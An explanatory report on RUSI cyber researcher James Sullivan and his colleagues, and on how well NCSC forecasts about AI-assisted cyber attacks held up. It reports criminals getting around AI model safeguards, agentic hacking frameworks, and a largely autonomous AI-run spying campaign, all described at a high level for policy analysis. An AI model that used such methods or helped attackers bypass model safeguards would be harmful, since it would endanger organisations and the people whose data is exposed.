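# James Sullivan and the RUSI cyber team on AI in cyber attack and defence

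## Who is James Sullivan, and what have they said about AI and cyber attacks?

James Sullivan directs cyber and technology research at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence and security think tank founded in 1831. His group studies attacks on computer systems by states and criminals, and how governments and companies can withstand them. AI has become part of that subject because a model that can find mistakes in software helps both the people who repair the software and the people who break into it. Analysts use the term "offence–defence balance" to describe whether a technology makes attacking or defending cheaper and more likely to succeed.

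Attackers can get into a network by phishing, a form of social engineering (attack by deceiving people) that uses messages to trick people into giving up passwords, money or access. They can also exploit a vulnerability, a flaw in software, until the victim installs a patch, the maker's update that removes the flaw. A zero-day is a flaw that has no fix yet. Once inside, criminals often plant ransomware, software that locks the victim's data so that they can demand payment, and many gangs also steal the data and threaten to publish it. Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, could in principle help with any of these steps and with the defence against them. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, advises the UK on cyber defence and has published forecasts of how AI will change the threat.

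### Career

Sullivan evaluated international cybercrime investigations as an intelligence analyst at the National Crime Agency, which pursues serious and organised crime in the UK, according to RUSI's profile page, *James Sullivan*. Sullivan then advised on cyber threats and risk management at Deloitte before joining RUSI and founding its cyber research group. The profile also lists contributions to the FT, BBC and CNN, and talks at the G7, the United Nations and the Counter Ransomware Initiative, an international coalition of governments.

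The group is young by RUSI's standards. The defence company BAE Systems (2019) described RUSI's cyber programme as newly formed when it agreed to support it for three years. Sullivan's background is in crime and risk, with no sign of work on machine learning, and most of Sullivan's public comments since have been on the same subjects.

### Sullivan's own words

A handful of searches of RUSI's site and the press found no statement by Sullivan about AI and cyber attacks. They did not cover evidence to Parliament, which may include one.

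The closest Sullivan has come to commenting on AI and cyber attacks is a remark on how ministers talk about cyber attacks. In November 2024 Pat McFadden, then a senior Cabinet minister, told a NATO conference in London that Russia could turn off the lights for millions of people with a cyber attack. Sullivan called the speech "a step backwards", according to The Record's *UK minister criticized over ‘hyperbolic’ speech on Russia’s cyber capabilities*. He also spoke to Computer Weekly about talk of doomsday scenarios.

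In the same speech, McFadden spoke of a "new AI arms race" and announced a Laboratory for AI Security Research. The laboratory describes itself as a partnership between the government, the Alan Turing Institute, two universities and the innovation company Plexal (LASR, 2024). The press coverage of the row concerned Russia and the power supply, and nothing in it connects Sullivan's criticism with the passage on AI, so it would be wrong to treat his remark as a verdict on warnings about AI.

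Jamie MacColl, a researcher in Sullivan's group, made the fuller argument against the speech. In RUSI's extract from the same article (2024), MacColl said that the claim about the lights was "not grounded in reality" and that such language did Russia's job for it, because Russian intelligence wants to create panic. Sullivan may or may not share all of this reasoning. In McFadden's defence, Chatham House's *Why cyber doomsday warnings do more harm than good* (2024), which criticised this kind of rhetoric, noted that the minister had framed the warning in the context of Ukraine.

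In March 2022, a week after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Sullivan told Sky News that Ukrainian power grids, financial systems and emergency services had all come under cyber attack, "but in a low-level way", so that Russia could always deny it. RUSI keeps the quotation under the headline *Ukraine invasion* (2022). Sullivan can hardly have meant, then, that Russia leaves power supplies alone, and the dispute with McFadden was more probably about scale and tone.

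Sullivan came closer to a technical forecast in *Russian Cyber Operations*, a RUSI commentary from late 2018 that went through the tools the UK and its allies had just attributed to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. One was Bad Rabbit, ransomware that disrupted the Kyiv underground and Odesa airport. It got in through fake updates for Adobe Flash, a once-common browser add-on. When a user clicked, the program encrypted the machine and showed a ransom note, and it could then spread to other computers on the same network. Sullivan took the attack as clear evidence that Russia could disrupt critical national infrastructure. But ordinary criminals also use fake updates, and Sullivan argued that this suited the GRU because victims would at first take the attack for a crime.

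From this, Sullivan concluded that knowing who was behind an attack did not change the steps needed to stop it, and that basic measures would remove most of the risk: updating the software on routers, changing their passwords, and teaching people to spot a fake update. Sullivan also wrote that there might be more "automated attacks" in future, which would infect more victims and give the attacker greater anonymity. The article does not mention AI, and by 2018 malicious programs had been spreading from machine to machine without human help for thirty years, so it would be hindsight to present this remark as an early warning about AI.

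Sullivan's best-documented judgement of a new technology concerns 5G, the mobile network standard. In January 2020 the UK government was deciding whether to let the Chinese company Huawei supply parts of the country's network. *Huawei, Not All the Way*, Sullivan's RUSI commentary on the decision, supported a compromise that would keep Huawei out of the sensitive core, which routes traffic and controls the network, but let it supply masts and antennae at the edge, where a failure usually affects only a small area. Sullivan argued that no equipment is wholly trustworthy, so a country has to decide how much risk it will tolerate and manage the rest through design, access controls and testing. Sullivan wrote that "5G is evolutionary technology, not revolutionary", and that past approaches to security still applied. Sullivan openly relied on the NCSC's expert view, and warned politicians against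 presenting political objections to China as technical ones, since that would undermine the authority of the UK's own experts.

The government reversed the decision in July 2020, ordering Huawei's equipment out of the 5G network by 2027, after new American sanctions had led the NCSC to revise its advice. Sullivan had told Voice of America that the storm over American threats would "blow over", in an interview that RUSI lists as *US Warns Information-Sharing at Risk as Britain Approves Huawei 5G Rollout*. The reversal shows how quickly an official technical assessment can change when the facts under it change, and that Sullivan underrated the politics. It does not refute the engineering argument, which concerned where the risks in a network lie. Sullivan returned to the point in December 2024, after Chinese hackers had got into several American telephone companies, writing on Bluesky that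 "just focusing on Huawei" had not dealt with the weaknesses of older telecoms networks.

Sullivan's other comments to the press are mostly about who attacks and why. After ransomware crippled Ireland's health service in May 2021, Sullivan told the Irish Times in *HSE cyberattackers tough to identify and even harder to catch* (2021) that professional gangs were responsible. Sullivan said the gangs work nine to five, have team leaders, coders and money-laundering specialists, and rent out their services for a cut of the proceeds. After hackers got into the UK's elections watchdog, Sullivan told the Independent in *Russia among ‘usual suspects’ after elections watchdog hack, expert suggests* (2023) that naming a culprit would be speculation at that point, though it was hard to ignore Russia and China. Sullivan added that most state operations exist to gather intelligence. In May 2024, after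 a breach of armed forces data, Sullivan told Metro in *China accused of hacking UK’s armed forces in huge cyberattack* (2024) that any compromise of data in such an organisation was a serious incident.

Sullivan's Bluesky posts, as preserved on a mirror of the account, are also mostly about professional crime and China. In December 2024 Sullivan recommended an article by the threat researcher Selena Larson on how criminal groups have become as persistent as state hackers. In March 2025 Sullivan recommended a piece by Ciaran Martin, the NCSC's first chief executive, on what Sullivan called a "profound change" in China as a cyber threat: China had prepared for disruptive operations against Western infrastructure. None of Sullivan's own posts on the mirror, which run from December 2024 to March 2025, deals with AI.

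Sullivan's latest substantial interview on record was in October 2025, on the broadcaster Gavin Esler's podcast *This Is Not a Drill*. In the excerpt that RUSI published as *The New Cyber War Explained* (2025), Sullivan said that a government can call another state a cyber threat and still improve economic relations with it. Sullivan also wondered whether British politicians understood cyber issues well enough, or had the will, to act.

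### Papers with colleagues

Sullivan's co-written papers are more detailed than the interviews, although shared authorship makes it impossible to tell which sentences are his. The most relevant here is *Ransomware: A Perfect Storm* (March 2021), in which Sullivan and Muir used threat intelligence from BAE Systems, then the programme's backer, to follow ransomware attacks from entry to extortion. They described the spread of double extortion, in which a gang locks the victim's systems and also threatens to publish stolen files. BAE Systems' *Ransomware Report calls for urgent action after surge in attacks* reports that gangs posted stolen data in more than 1,200 attacks in 2020.

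Sullivan and Muir wanted governments to consider new measures, including a legal ban on ransom payments and better national preparation for an attack. They also wanted action on penetration-testing tools, which security staff use to find weak points in their own systems by attacking them, and which ransomware gangs had started using in real attacks. AI models that find vulnerabilities pose the same problem today. The paper's summary describes ransomware as "spiralling out of control", which is evidence that Sullivan's complaint about McFadden doesn't reflect a general habit of playing threats down.

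Sullivan later co-wrote *The Scourge of Ransomware* (MacColl, Hüsch and colleagues, 2024) with six others, drawing on interviews with victims and the specialists who help them recover. It found that criminals earn more by extorting victims who have lost access to their own systems than by exploiting stolen data in other ways. He also co-wrote a companion paper, *‘Your Data is Stolen and Encrypted’* (Hüsch, Mott and colleagues), which reported that victims thought better of the NCSC than of the police, but that many were unsure what the NCSC did or how bad an attack had to be before it would help.

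Two further papers deal with national policy. Conrad Prince, a former government cyber security ambassador, and Sullivan looked ahead in *The UK Cyber Strategy* to the successor to the government's 2016 cyber plan. They asked how to involve the private sector, whether the row over Huawei was hiding wider problems with foreign technology, how far central government should run the programme, and what the UK should do abroad after Brexit. None of the four questions was about AI. Sullivan and Lucas argued for managed risk in 5G at greater length in *5G Cyber Security*. They suggested that states identify the advanced technologies in which they need more suppliers or a domestic industry. AI would be an obvious candidate now, but they name no technologies in their summary.

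### What RUSI has published about AI

RUSI itself has said more. On RUSI's *Cyber and Tech* page, the group promises to explain technical subjects in plain language, "cutting through hyperbole and alarmist headlines", and lists the emerging role of AI among the matters that need informed debate. *Technology-enabled Threats*, an undated RUSI programme description, states more definitely that AI "will intensify threats to digital security", and gives malware that uses AI and automated social engineering as examples.

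Sullivan is listed first among the experts on that page, but the text is unsigned, and his place on the list doesn't show that he wrote it. The prediction also commits RUSI to little. It gives no date or scale and leaves out what AI might do for defenders, so almost any later event would fit it. According to the same page, one of the programme's tasks is to describe the effects of new technologies more precisely, and the prediction is at best a starting point for that.

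More recently, RUSI has made AI the "principal focus" of its *Disruptive Technologies* programme, where Sullivan is again listed first on the team. The programme includes a taskforce on the risks of giving outside organisations access to frontier AI models. Individual colleagues have gone further than RUSI's institutional texts. Joseph Jarnecki, a research fellow in the group, told the BBC that AI could help hackers imitate the tone of official letters, which criminals had found difficult. RUSI includes the quotation on its *Artificial Intelligence* page. It has also published outside authors, including a May 2026 guest commentary on AI that finds vulnerabilities. These views belong to the people who expressed them, and RUSI's own publications carry a notice to that effect.

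### Money and independence

The group has close ties to the officials whose forecasts it discusses. It runs the UK Cyber Effects Network, which brings industry, academia and government together to discuss offensive cyber operations. The National Cyber Force, the UK's unit for such operations, sponsors the network and renewed the arrangement with RUSI in May 2026, according to WiredGov's *RUSI and the National Cyber Force Renew Their Partnership* (2026). GCHQ, the NCSC's parent organisation, runs the force jointly with the Ministry of Defence. An NCSC team also directly helped fund RUSI's *Ransomware Harms and the Victim Experience*, a project Sullivan worked on. The group's distinguished fellows now include Martin, former NCSC technical director Ian Levy and former GCHQ head Robert Hannigan.

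Government money also paid for *UK National Security Advantage from Disruptive Technologies* (Hüsch and Buckley, 2025), a study of technologies including AI, which Sullivan supported and helped edit. Hüsch and Buckley interviewed 57 people, 30 of whom worked in the public sector. Much of the evidence therefore comes from inside the institutions under study. This is as much a strength as a weakness, because few outsiders get to question intelligence staff at all.

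The group has criticised its funders despite these ties. Hüsch and Buckley reported that the government's ambitions for these technologies remained "largely undefined", and the work on ransomware victims included complaints about the NCSC's unclear role. Sullivan was blunt about a serving minister. But the ties do affect how much weight to give the group's agreement. If a RUSI researcher finds an NCSC forecast on AI convincing, that opinion is informed, but it should count for less than independent confirmation because the researcher may share sources and former colleagues with the forecasters. Incident figures and tests of what AI models can do are better evidence of whether the forecast was right.

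## What did the NCSC forecast about AI and cyber attacks, and was it right?

The NCSC published two forecasts about AI and cyber attacks before AI-assisted hacking surged in autumn 2026. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* came out in January 2024 and covered the next two years. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* followed in May 2025. Both draw on classified intelligence as well as published research, so outsiders can check the predictions but not all of the evidence behind them.

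The forecasts use a scale common to British intelligence analysts, in which each phrase stands for a range of probabilities:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

When the NCSC calls something a "realistic possibility", it means the odds are slightly worse than even, although the phrase sounds like a warning. Events that it calls "unlikely" should still happen about three times in ten.

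### Phishing and unskilled attackers

In its 2024 assessment, the NCSC expected AI to help attackers most with social engineering. It judged that AI would almost certainly make this kind of deception more effective and harder to detect, because language models can write messages without the spelling and grammar mistakes that often reveal phishing. It expected novice criminals and activists to gain the most, from a low base, and states and organised gangs to gain somewhat less.

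Attackers do use AI for phishing. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a May report on hackers' use of AI, describes attackers who asked models to map the finance, security and personnel departments of large companies. This would help them tailor messages to staff with valuable access. Google does not say how many people fell for such messages, so the claim that AI makes phishing more effective is plausible but unmeasured.

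The idea that AI would help most with deception has held up less well. The AI developer Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The most common use was making malware (malicious software) and similar tools, which 67.3% of the accounts had done, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). The sample is biased, because a request for malware is easier to spot than a request for a polite email. But the NCSC had already shifted its emphasis by May 2025, when it made the better forecast, judging that the most significant development would highly likely be AI that helps attackers find and exploit flaws in software.

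The 2025 assessment also predicted that new tools would reach unskilled attackers through skilled criminals, who would get around the safeguards on AI models, adapt AI products meant for penetration testing, and rent out the results. Events have followed this forecast closely. In November 2026 the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* warned of attacks using "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets an AI model carry out a series of hacking steps by itself. Developers originally built these frameworks for authorised security tests, and Sullivan and Muir raised the same problem with testing tools in 2021. The journalist Alexander Martin reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) that attackers combine the frameworks with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers.

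It is harder to tell whether this has created more criminals. James Babbage of the National Crime Agency said in a 2024 NCSC press release that AI services were increasing their number. But incident reports would look much the same whether the attacks came from experienced criminals with cheaper tools or from many beginners, and the NCSC's post describes the tools more than the people who use them.

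George Balston had drawn attention to the open models two months earlier, in RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file containing what the model has learned, so anyone with enough computing power can run it and nobody can recall it. Balston put the cost of renting hardware for one of the best such models at £31,000–34,000 a month, which would deter most beginners. But hosting companies sell access to the same models, and none of the five Balston checked publicly documented a compulsory safety filter on every request and answer. Most known misuse at the time still involved closed models, which their developers can patch or withdraw.

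Balston cited the NCSC's 2025 assessment in support, but the assessment was more cautious about open models than Balston's summary. It said only that they were "likely" to lower the barrier to building AI tools, and it was referring to defensive tools as well as offensive ones.

### Malware and skilled states

In 2024 the NCSC thought AI would likely make writing malware more efficient, but that human expertise would remain essential and any gain was highly likely to go to attackers who were already capable. But a table in the same document shows novices gaining more in tools than organised gangs, which makes this forecast hard to judge. The NCSC also said that AI could produce malware that evades security filters only if it was trained on good examples, and that there was a realistic possibility that the most capable states had enough of them.

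Good data turned out to be less of a barrier than the NCSC had forecast. Google examined a malicious Android program, first identified by the security company ESET, that queries one of Google's own commercial models as it runs and uses the answers to choose its next action on the victim's phone. Google also found that suspected Russian hackers attacking Ukrainian organisations had used AI to disguise malware by padding it with harmless code. Both findings came after the two-year forecast period had ended, and the NCSC had warned that a breakthrough in AI would change its conclusions, so they are better evidence that the forecast became outdated quickly than that it was wrong when it was made.

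In Google's most striking case, it concluded with "high confidence" that criminals had used an AI model to find and exploit a zero-day flaw in a popular administration tool. The flaw let an attacker who had a valid password skip the second step of a login. Google inferred the use of AI from the exploit's code, which contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. The criminals had planned to attack many victims at once, and Google thinks its discovery of the flaw may have stopped them. Their own errors would probably have hindered the attack too, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026).

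Balston described this case as consistent with the NCSC's 2025 judgement that AI would make intrusions more effective and efficient. It is, but so is almost any successful use of AI. The NCSC made a more specific judgement in the same assessment, that in the near term only highly capable states would realise AI's full potential in advanced operations, but in this case a criminal group had an AI-assisted zero-day. One foiled plan is too little evidence to overturn that judgement, though it suggests that states' lead over criminals was shorter than the NCSC thought.

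States have also moved quickly. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI autonomously across nearly all stages of a spying campaign (Adamski, Joyce and Ames, 2025, *The dawn of AI-orchestrated cyberattacks*). Google later described a suspected Chinese group that used AI agents, with little human oversight, to look for weaknesses at a Japanese technology firm. Anthropic expects attacks to become far more autonomous as hackers build better software around the models.

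Six months before Anthropic's report on the Chinese campaign, the NCSC had called fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely" in the period to 2027. The campaign automated "nearly all stages" rather than all of them, so the forecast still holds, and "unlikely" meant a probability of 25–35%, which did not rule such attacks out. But the forecast could still prove wrong, because the campaign came close to full automation and 2027 has not begun.

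### The race to patch

Once a software maker discloses a flaw, attackers try to use it before customers install the patch. The NCSC said in 2024 that the time between disclosure and attack was already shrinking and that AI was highly likely to speed this up. By May 2025 it said the time had fallen to days and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further.

Some criminals now start scanning the internet for exposed systems within hours or days of a flaw's publication, according to *Google warns artificial intelligence is accelerating cyberattacks and zero-day exploits*, Security Affairs' summary of Google's report. This fits the forecast but does not test it properly, because scanning is only a step before an attack and a few fast cases do not show the average. The time between publication and attack had also been falling before AI could contribute much. Many attackers do not need the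 speed. Alexander Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the NCSC's 2026 annual review found even state-linked hackers often got in through flaws that the victims could have patched earlier.

### More attacks, or new kinds of attack?

In 2024 the NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks within two years. British figures offer only partial support. In its annual reviews, the agency reported 430 incidents that needed its help in 2024, 89 of them nationally significant, and 429 in 2025, 204 of them nationally significant. In the year to August 2026 it dealt with 337, of which it classed 80 as nationally significant, according to The IT Nerd (2026), in *UK warns AI-powered ransomware will likely target critical infrastructure by 2028*. The serious cases therefore more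 than doubled and then fell by more than half, while the total stayed level and then fell by about a fifth.

The caseload is a rough measure, since it depends on who asks for help and how the NCSC classifies incidents. Still, a large effect of AI on the volume of attacks should have been visible by August 2026, and it wasn't. Alexander Martin (2026) noted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at record rates in late September, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. This was still the case when the NCSC launched its annual review on 3 November.

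Three weeks later the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Delays in reporting may explain the change, because victims can take weeks to discover a breach. Martin's article on the announcement gives no figure for the rise.

Japan does have figures from its privacy regulator, which counts reported cases of unauthorised access to personal data. According to *Double Trouble* (2026), by the staff of Nippon.com, companies reported fewer than 200 incidents a month from April to June, then 830 in the first 16 days of October. September's total was 303, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026), so the daily rate rose from about 10 in September to about 52 in early October. The count leaves out financial and telecoms firms. The headline figure of 260 million people affected, about twice Japan's population,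 includes many people more than once.

The regulator's count does not measure AI's role in the breaches, and Nippon.com writes only that many "are thought" to involve it. One attack on a shared supplier can also produce reports from many customers. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) reports that a single breach at the Japanese company Plaid in November affected about 2,200 firms. It also cites a private survey that traced 52 of that month's 237 breaches to suppliers of online business services, up from fewer than ten a month until the summer. The number of separate attacks has probably grown less than the number of reports, but a fivefold jump within weeks is too large to be explained by multiple reports of the same attacks alone.

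The predicted surge in volume therefore seems to have arrived, but some months after the 2024 forecast's two-year period ended, and with far more capable models than the NCSC was writing about.

The NCSC was more accurate about the kind of attack to expect. In both assessments, it said that AI would mostly improve existing methods, and in the second it judged this highly likely to hold to 2027. Lindy Cameron, the NCSC's chief executive in 2024, called the use of AI in attacks "evolutionary not revolutionary". The November 2026 post supports this view, reporting that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of the attacks. The AI frameworks work faster than human hackers, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. They are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now.

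A company can still suffer its first serious breach through known techniques, because an attacker can now find in minutes a forgotten access key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The NCSC's language has also changed. On 1 December it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. That title is hard to reconcile with calling the models "evolutionary", even if the word still suits the attacks.

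Its newer forecasts are easier to test because they are more specific. The annual review calls it highly likely that criminals or states will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on the UK's critical infrastructure by 2028.

Sullivan has made no known public comment on either the 2024 or the 2025 assessment. Richard Horne, the NCSC's current chief executive, forecast in RUSI's annual security lecture that attackers would likely use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology across essential services. RUSI's account of the lecture, *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, does not mention Sullivan. Within Sullivan's group, MacColl has made the most developed argument on the subject.

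### The economics of ransomware

MacColl and guest contributor Will Lyne published RUSI's *Beyond the Hype* before the autumn surge. They argued that AI had not fundamentally changed cybercrime, and that people who predict a revolution, especially security marketers, misunderstand what makes criminals change.

Criminals want profit, and poor security gives them a practically unlimited supply of victims. A gang whose phishing emails work has little reason to try anything else, so it innovates only when something, such as better defences, cuts its income. Lyne and MacColl took their evidence from the history of ransomware. When it took off in the late 2010s, it relied on elements that criminals had used in banking malware for nearly a decade. Gangs changed their business model instead, targeting organisations, which could pay more than individuals, and dividing the work among specialists. Cryptocurrency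 gave them a reliable way to collect the money, and they built brands so that victims would trust them in negotiations.

A new way into networks is less useful to ransomware gangs if they already have plenty of potential victims. The Cl0p gang used a flaw in MOVEit, a program for transferring files, to compromise data relating to more than a thousand victims at once, and then apparently struggled to manage them. Lyne and MacColl therefore expected models that find vulnerabilities, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, to have little effect on the number of ransomware victims.

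The uses of AI they could document were mostly mundane. In leaked chats, members of the BlackBasta gang discussed using ChatGPT for phishing, fixing their software and checking stolen email addresses. JADEPUFFER, which press reports had presented as ransomware run by an AI agent, still needed a person to direct targeting, build the infrastructure and oversee each stage.

Lyne and MacColl thought AI would matter more after the break-in. Gangs copy entire databases but lack the staff, and often the English, to find the valuable parts. A group called FulcrumSec has used a language model to search stolen files for leverage, then used what it found in negotiations with the victim. Gangs also hold a lot of old data because they keep it even after victims pay, as the National Crime Agency discovered when it disrupted the LockBit gang in 2024. Leak Bazaar, a criminal marketplace that opened in March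 2026, was set up to sell such data.

This argument is closer to the official forecast than the title suggests, because the NCSC said in 2024 that attackers would almost certainly use AI to analyse stolen data faster, and that this would make attacks more damaging. The evidence is thin, as Lyne and MacColl acknowledged. One gang's experiment and one new marketplace do not overturn the earlier finding by MacColl, Sullivan and others that locking victims out of their systems pays better.

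The autumn rise counts against part of Lyne and MacColl's argument. They thought widespread use of AI agents unlikely unless existing methods became much less profitable. By November organisations in several sectors were reporting attacks with such agents, and there is no sign that criminal profits had collapsed first. The most likely explanation is that switching had become easier and cheaper, because a gang can now use a ready-made framework and a cheap model without developing anything itself. Lyne and MacColl call most criminals followers, and followers can move quickly once someone else has done the work.

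They also expected AI to help gangs profit from data they already had "as opposed to acquiring more of it". In Japan, however, attackers acquired a great deal more data. The private survey there did find that attackers were singling out companies that hold large amounts of personal information, which at least fits the view that criminals see growing value in data.

It is still unclear whether the NCSC was right about ransomware. Neither its post nor the Japanese figures separate extortion from spying and theft, and more break-ins may not lead to more ransoms if a gang can negotiate with only so many victims at a time. The best test would be the number of ransom demands and payments in late 2026. If they have risen in step with the break-ins, access to victims was scarcer than Lyne and MacColl believed.

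## Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

The autumn rise in AI-assisted attacks shows that attackers gain from the new models, but not that they gain more than defenders do. A model can find the same flaw for either side, and the flaw helps whoever acts on it first. An attacker needs only a working attack and a victim, while defence takes longer and involves more people. The software's maker has to write a patch, and then every customer has to check that it doesn't break other programs before installing it on every affected machine. Finding flaws faster doesn't by itself speed up the patching, testing or installation.

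An invented example shows how much the later steps matter. Suppose a flaw becomes public on day 0, criminals have an attack ready on day 20, and a company installs the patch on day 30. The company's systems are exposed for the 10 days in between.

| Invented case | Attack ready | Patch installed | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side uses AI | Day 20 | Day 30 | 10 |
| Only the attackers speed up | Day 2 | Day 30 | 28 |
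| Both sides speed up | Day 2 | Day 5 | 3 |

In the last case, the attackers have become ten times faster and the company only six times faster, yet the company is safer than it was at the start. Exposure depends on the number of days between the two dates, so a defender can gain from AI even if attackers speed up by a larger factor.

But companies won't all speed up together. If half of them patch on day 5 and the other half still take until day 30, average exposure rises from 10 days to 15.5. With these numbers, 72% of companies would have to speed up to bring the average back to 10 days.

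The example also assumes that both sides learn of the flaw on the same day. A maker that finds it first can prepare the patch in secret. If an attacker finds it first, there is no patch to install, and users stay exposed until somebody else finds and fixes the flaw.

### Finding the flaws first

RUSI's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* (May 2026), by guest contributor Aybars Tuncdogan, makes the case for defenders to adopt AI quickly. Its main example is Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model whose preview version reportedly helped find 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus, had found 22, 14 of them high-severity. Nobody disclosed how severe the 271 were, so it is unclear how much danger the newer model removed.

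Such flaws can be valuable. Tuncdogan notes that an attack using a browser zero-day can sell for between a few hundred thousand and several million dollars. Tuncdogan also cites research by the think tank RAND, which found that zero-day attacks stayed useful for an average of 6.9 years after their private discovery. A maker that finds and repairs an old flaw may therefore disable an attack that somebody else already has.

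Tuncdogan expects the greatest danger during the transition, before defenders have adapted. People had similar worries in the 2000s about Metasploit and other easy-to-use hacking tools. Attackers used them, but defenders did too, and the tools became a normal part of security testing. If both sides have comparable AI, Tuncdogan argues, the advantage will shift to whatever has not yet been automated, such as niche skills, operations against physical equipment, or the use of insiders.

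The comparison with Metasploit is only partly reassuring. A person had to direct such tools, whereas AI agents can increasingly find a weakness and attack it with little guidance, as Tuncdogan acknowledges. Firefox is also a favourable case for defenders because it has a capable maker and most copies update themselves, while much of the software in hospitals and factories has neither advantage.

Tuncdogan also worries that the UK will depend on foreign companies for its defence. A supplier could raise its prices or change its safety rules, and export controls could cut off access. Defenders would also have to feed source code and system plans into somebody else's product to check sensitive systems. Tuncdogan doesn't think the UK can afford to build everything itself, and recommends using the best commercial models for ordinary work while developing British and open-source tools for secret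 material. A UK-controlled platform could send each task to a suitable model and switch suppliers if one became unreliable.

This would protect secrets, but the most sensitive systems might get the weaker scanner, because Tuncdogan expects commercial tools to stay ahead in some tasks. The proposed remedy is for organisations to run both commercial and British tools and tell bodies such as the NCSC which flaws the British ones miss.

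### Why defenders may be slower

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, doubts that attackers and defenders would benefit equally from equally good tools. In September 2026 he argued in NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* that defenders can't use AI in the way attackers can. An attack gives a clear signal when it works, which an automated system needs to tell whether to stop or try something else. Defence often has no such signal, because a quiet network may be secure or may contain an unnoticed intruder.

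Mistakes also tend to do more harm to defenders than to attackers. When an attacker's program fails, the attacker can usually try again. A defender works on live systems, where a bad patch or firewall rule can stop the business as thoroughly as a hacker could. Chismon therefore wants a person to weigh each action and be accountable for it, which slows the defence down. Alexander Martin reported that Chismon suggested starting with low-risk jobs, such as summarising intelligence about threats, and judging other uses partly by how far their effects would reach and whether staff could reverse them.

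This argument is strong for running networks but weaker for writing software. A developer can test a fix on a copy of the program and automatically check whether the original attack still works. Defenders could therefore gain a great deal from using AI to write software and much less from using it to run networks. Even so, the NCSC is building a system called Cyber Shield that should use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure.

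The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made a similar point about reliability a year earlier in *Tipping the Scales* (2025). The paper concluded that AI had on balance helped defenders until then, by letting them watch more systems and respond in real time, but gave reasons why this might not last. One was the cost of running the best models, since a defender has to check everything it owns while an attacker can spend the same money on one promising part. Another was that AI might automate attacks from start to finish, which would remove the months of planning that have limited the use of cyber attacks in war.

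### Two heads of the NCSC

Ciaran Martin, the NCSC's first chief executive and now a professor at Oxford University, was more hopeful in June 2025. In a Computer Weekly interview, *Ciaran Martin* (2025), he said AI offered attackers no "magic new tools" but made it much easier to do something disruptive. Both sides scan for vulnerabilities, he said, attackers to exploit them and defenders to patch them, and "by and large, that has to come out in our favour". Asked who had the advantage overall, he said it was too early to tell.

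His optimism rests mainly on economics. Criminals didn't build the technology they abuse, while market economies produce both the technology and companies willing to pay to protect it. Attackers gain from being reckless, but governments can change companies' incentives. He thought British law had long pressed companies hard to protect personal data but only lightly to keep their services running.

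His own research gives grounds for more caution. He argues that cyberspace has avoided catastrophe partly because the most dangerous capabilities stayed with states that understood some of the risks, and partly because defenders could usually use the same advanced code for defence. He thinks AI puts both conditions in doubt. Cheap scanning may well help a large bank more than it helps the bank's attackers, but it could also give a reckless group its first chance of breaking into a small hospital.

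Richard Horne, the NCSC's current head, thinks AI's eventual effect could be positive if suppliers use it to find and fix weaknesses throughout a product's life, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats*. Until then, he expects organisations with poor security to be more exposed and the pressure to patch quickly to grow.

Evidence supports both halves of this view. According to Alexander Martin, Horne said in November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the project behind Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand in a month. Those repairs should make future software safer, but in the meantime customers have a lot to install. Horne's forecast depends on how many customers keep up, which the number of patches issued doesn't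 measure.

### Is it the right question?

Some researchers doubt that the question has a single answer. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, collected nine arguments that cyberspace favours attackers, nine that it favours defenders, and 48 propositions about cyber conflict gathered by other scholars. Lohn then considered how each would change at several levels of AI progress, from the technology as it stood to systems that break what now look like hard limits. Lohn listed 44 separate effects, some of which help attackers and some defenders.

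The balance between attackers and defenders is hard to judge partly because people mean different things by it. It can refer to how tempting it is to attack, how much each side spends, how much damage attacks do, or how much inconvenience security causes. AI could make attacks both more frequent and less damaging, so two analysts using different definitions could give opposite answers and both be right. The old arguments also conflict, since attackers need only one success but must get through every layer of defence between them and their goal.

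Lohn calls the individual judgements preliminary. The 44 effects also differ in size, so a single large one, such as cheap automated intrusion, could outweigh many small ones. The study is more useful as a list of things to measure than as evidence that AI will favour neither side.

Tom Johansmeyer went further in *AI and Cyber*, an earlier guest commentary for RUSI (2025), suggesting that attackers versus defenders may be an outdated way to look at AI. He preferred the scholar Jenny Jun's proposal to study what drives people to develop and use it. He mainly argued against fear, saying that the idea of "cyberwar", which analysts predicted in 1993, had kept its hold for decades despite weak evidence. He noticed that writing about AI attacks relied on words like "could" and "may", and took this as a sign that there was too little experience to draw on.

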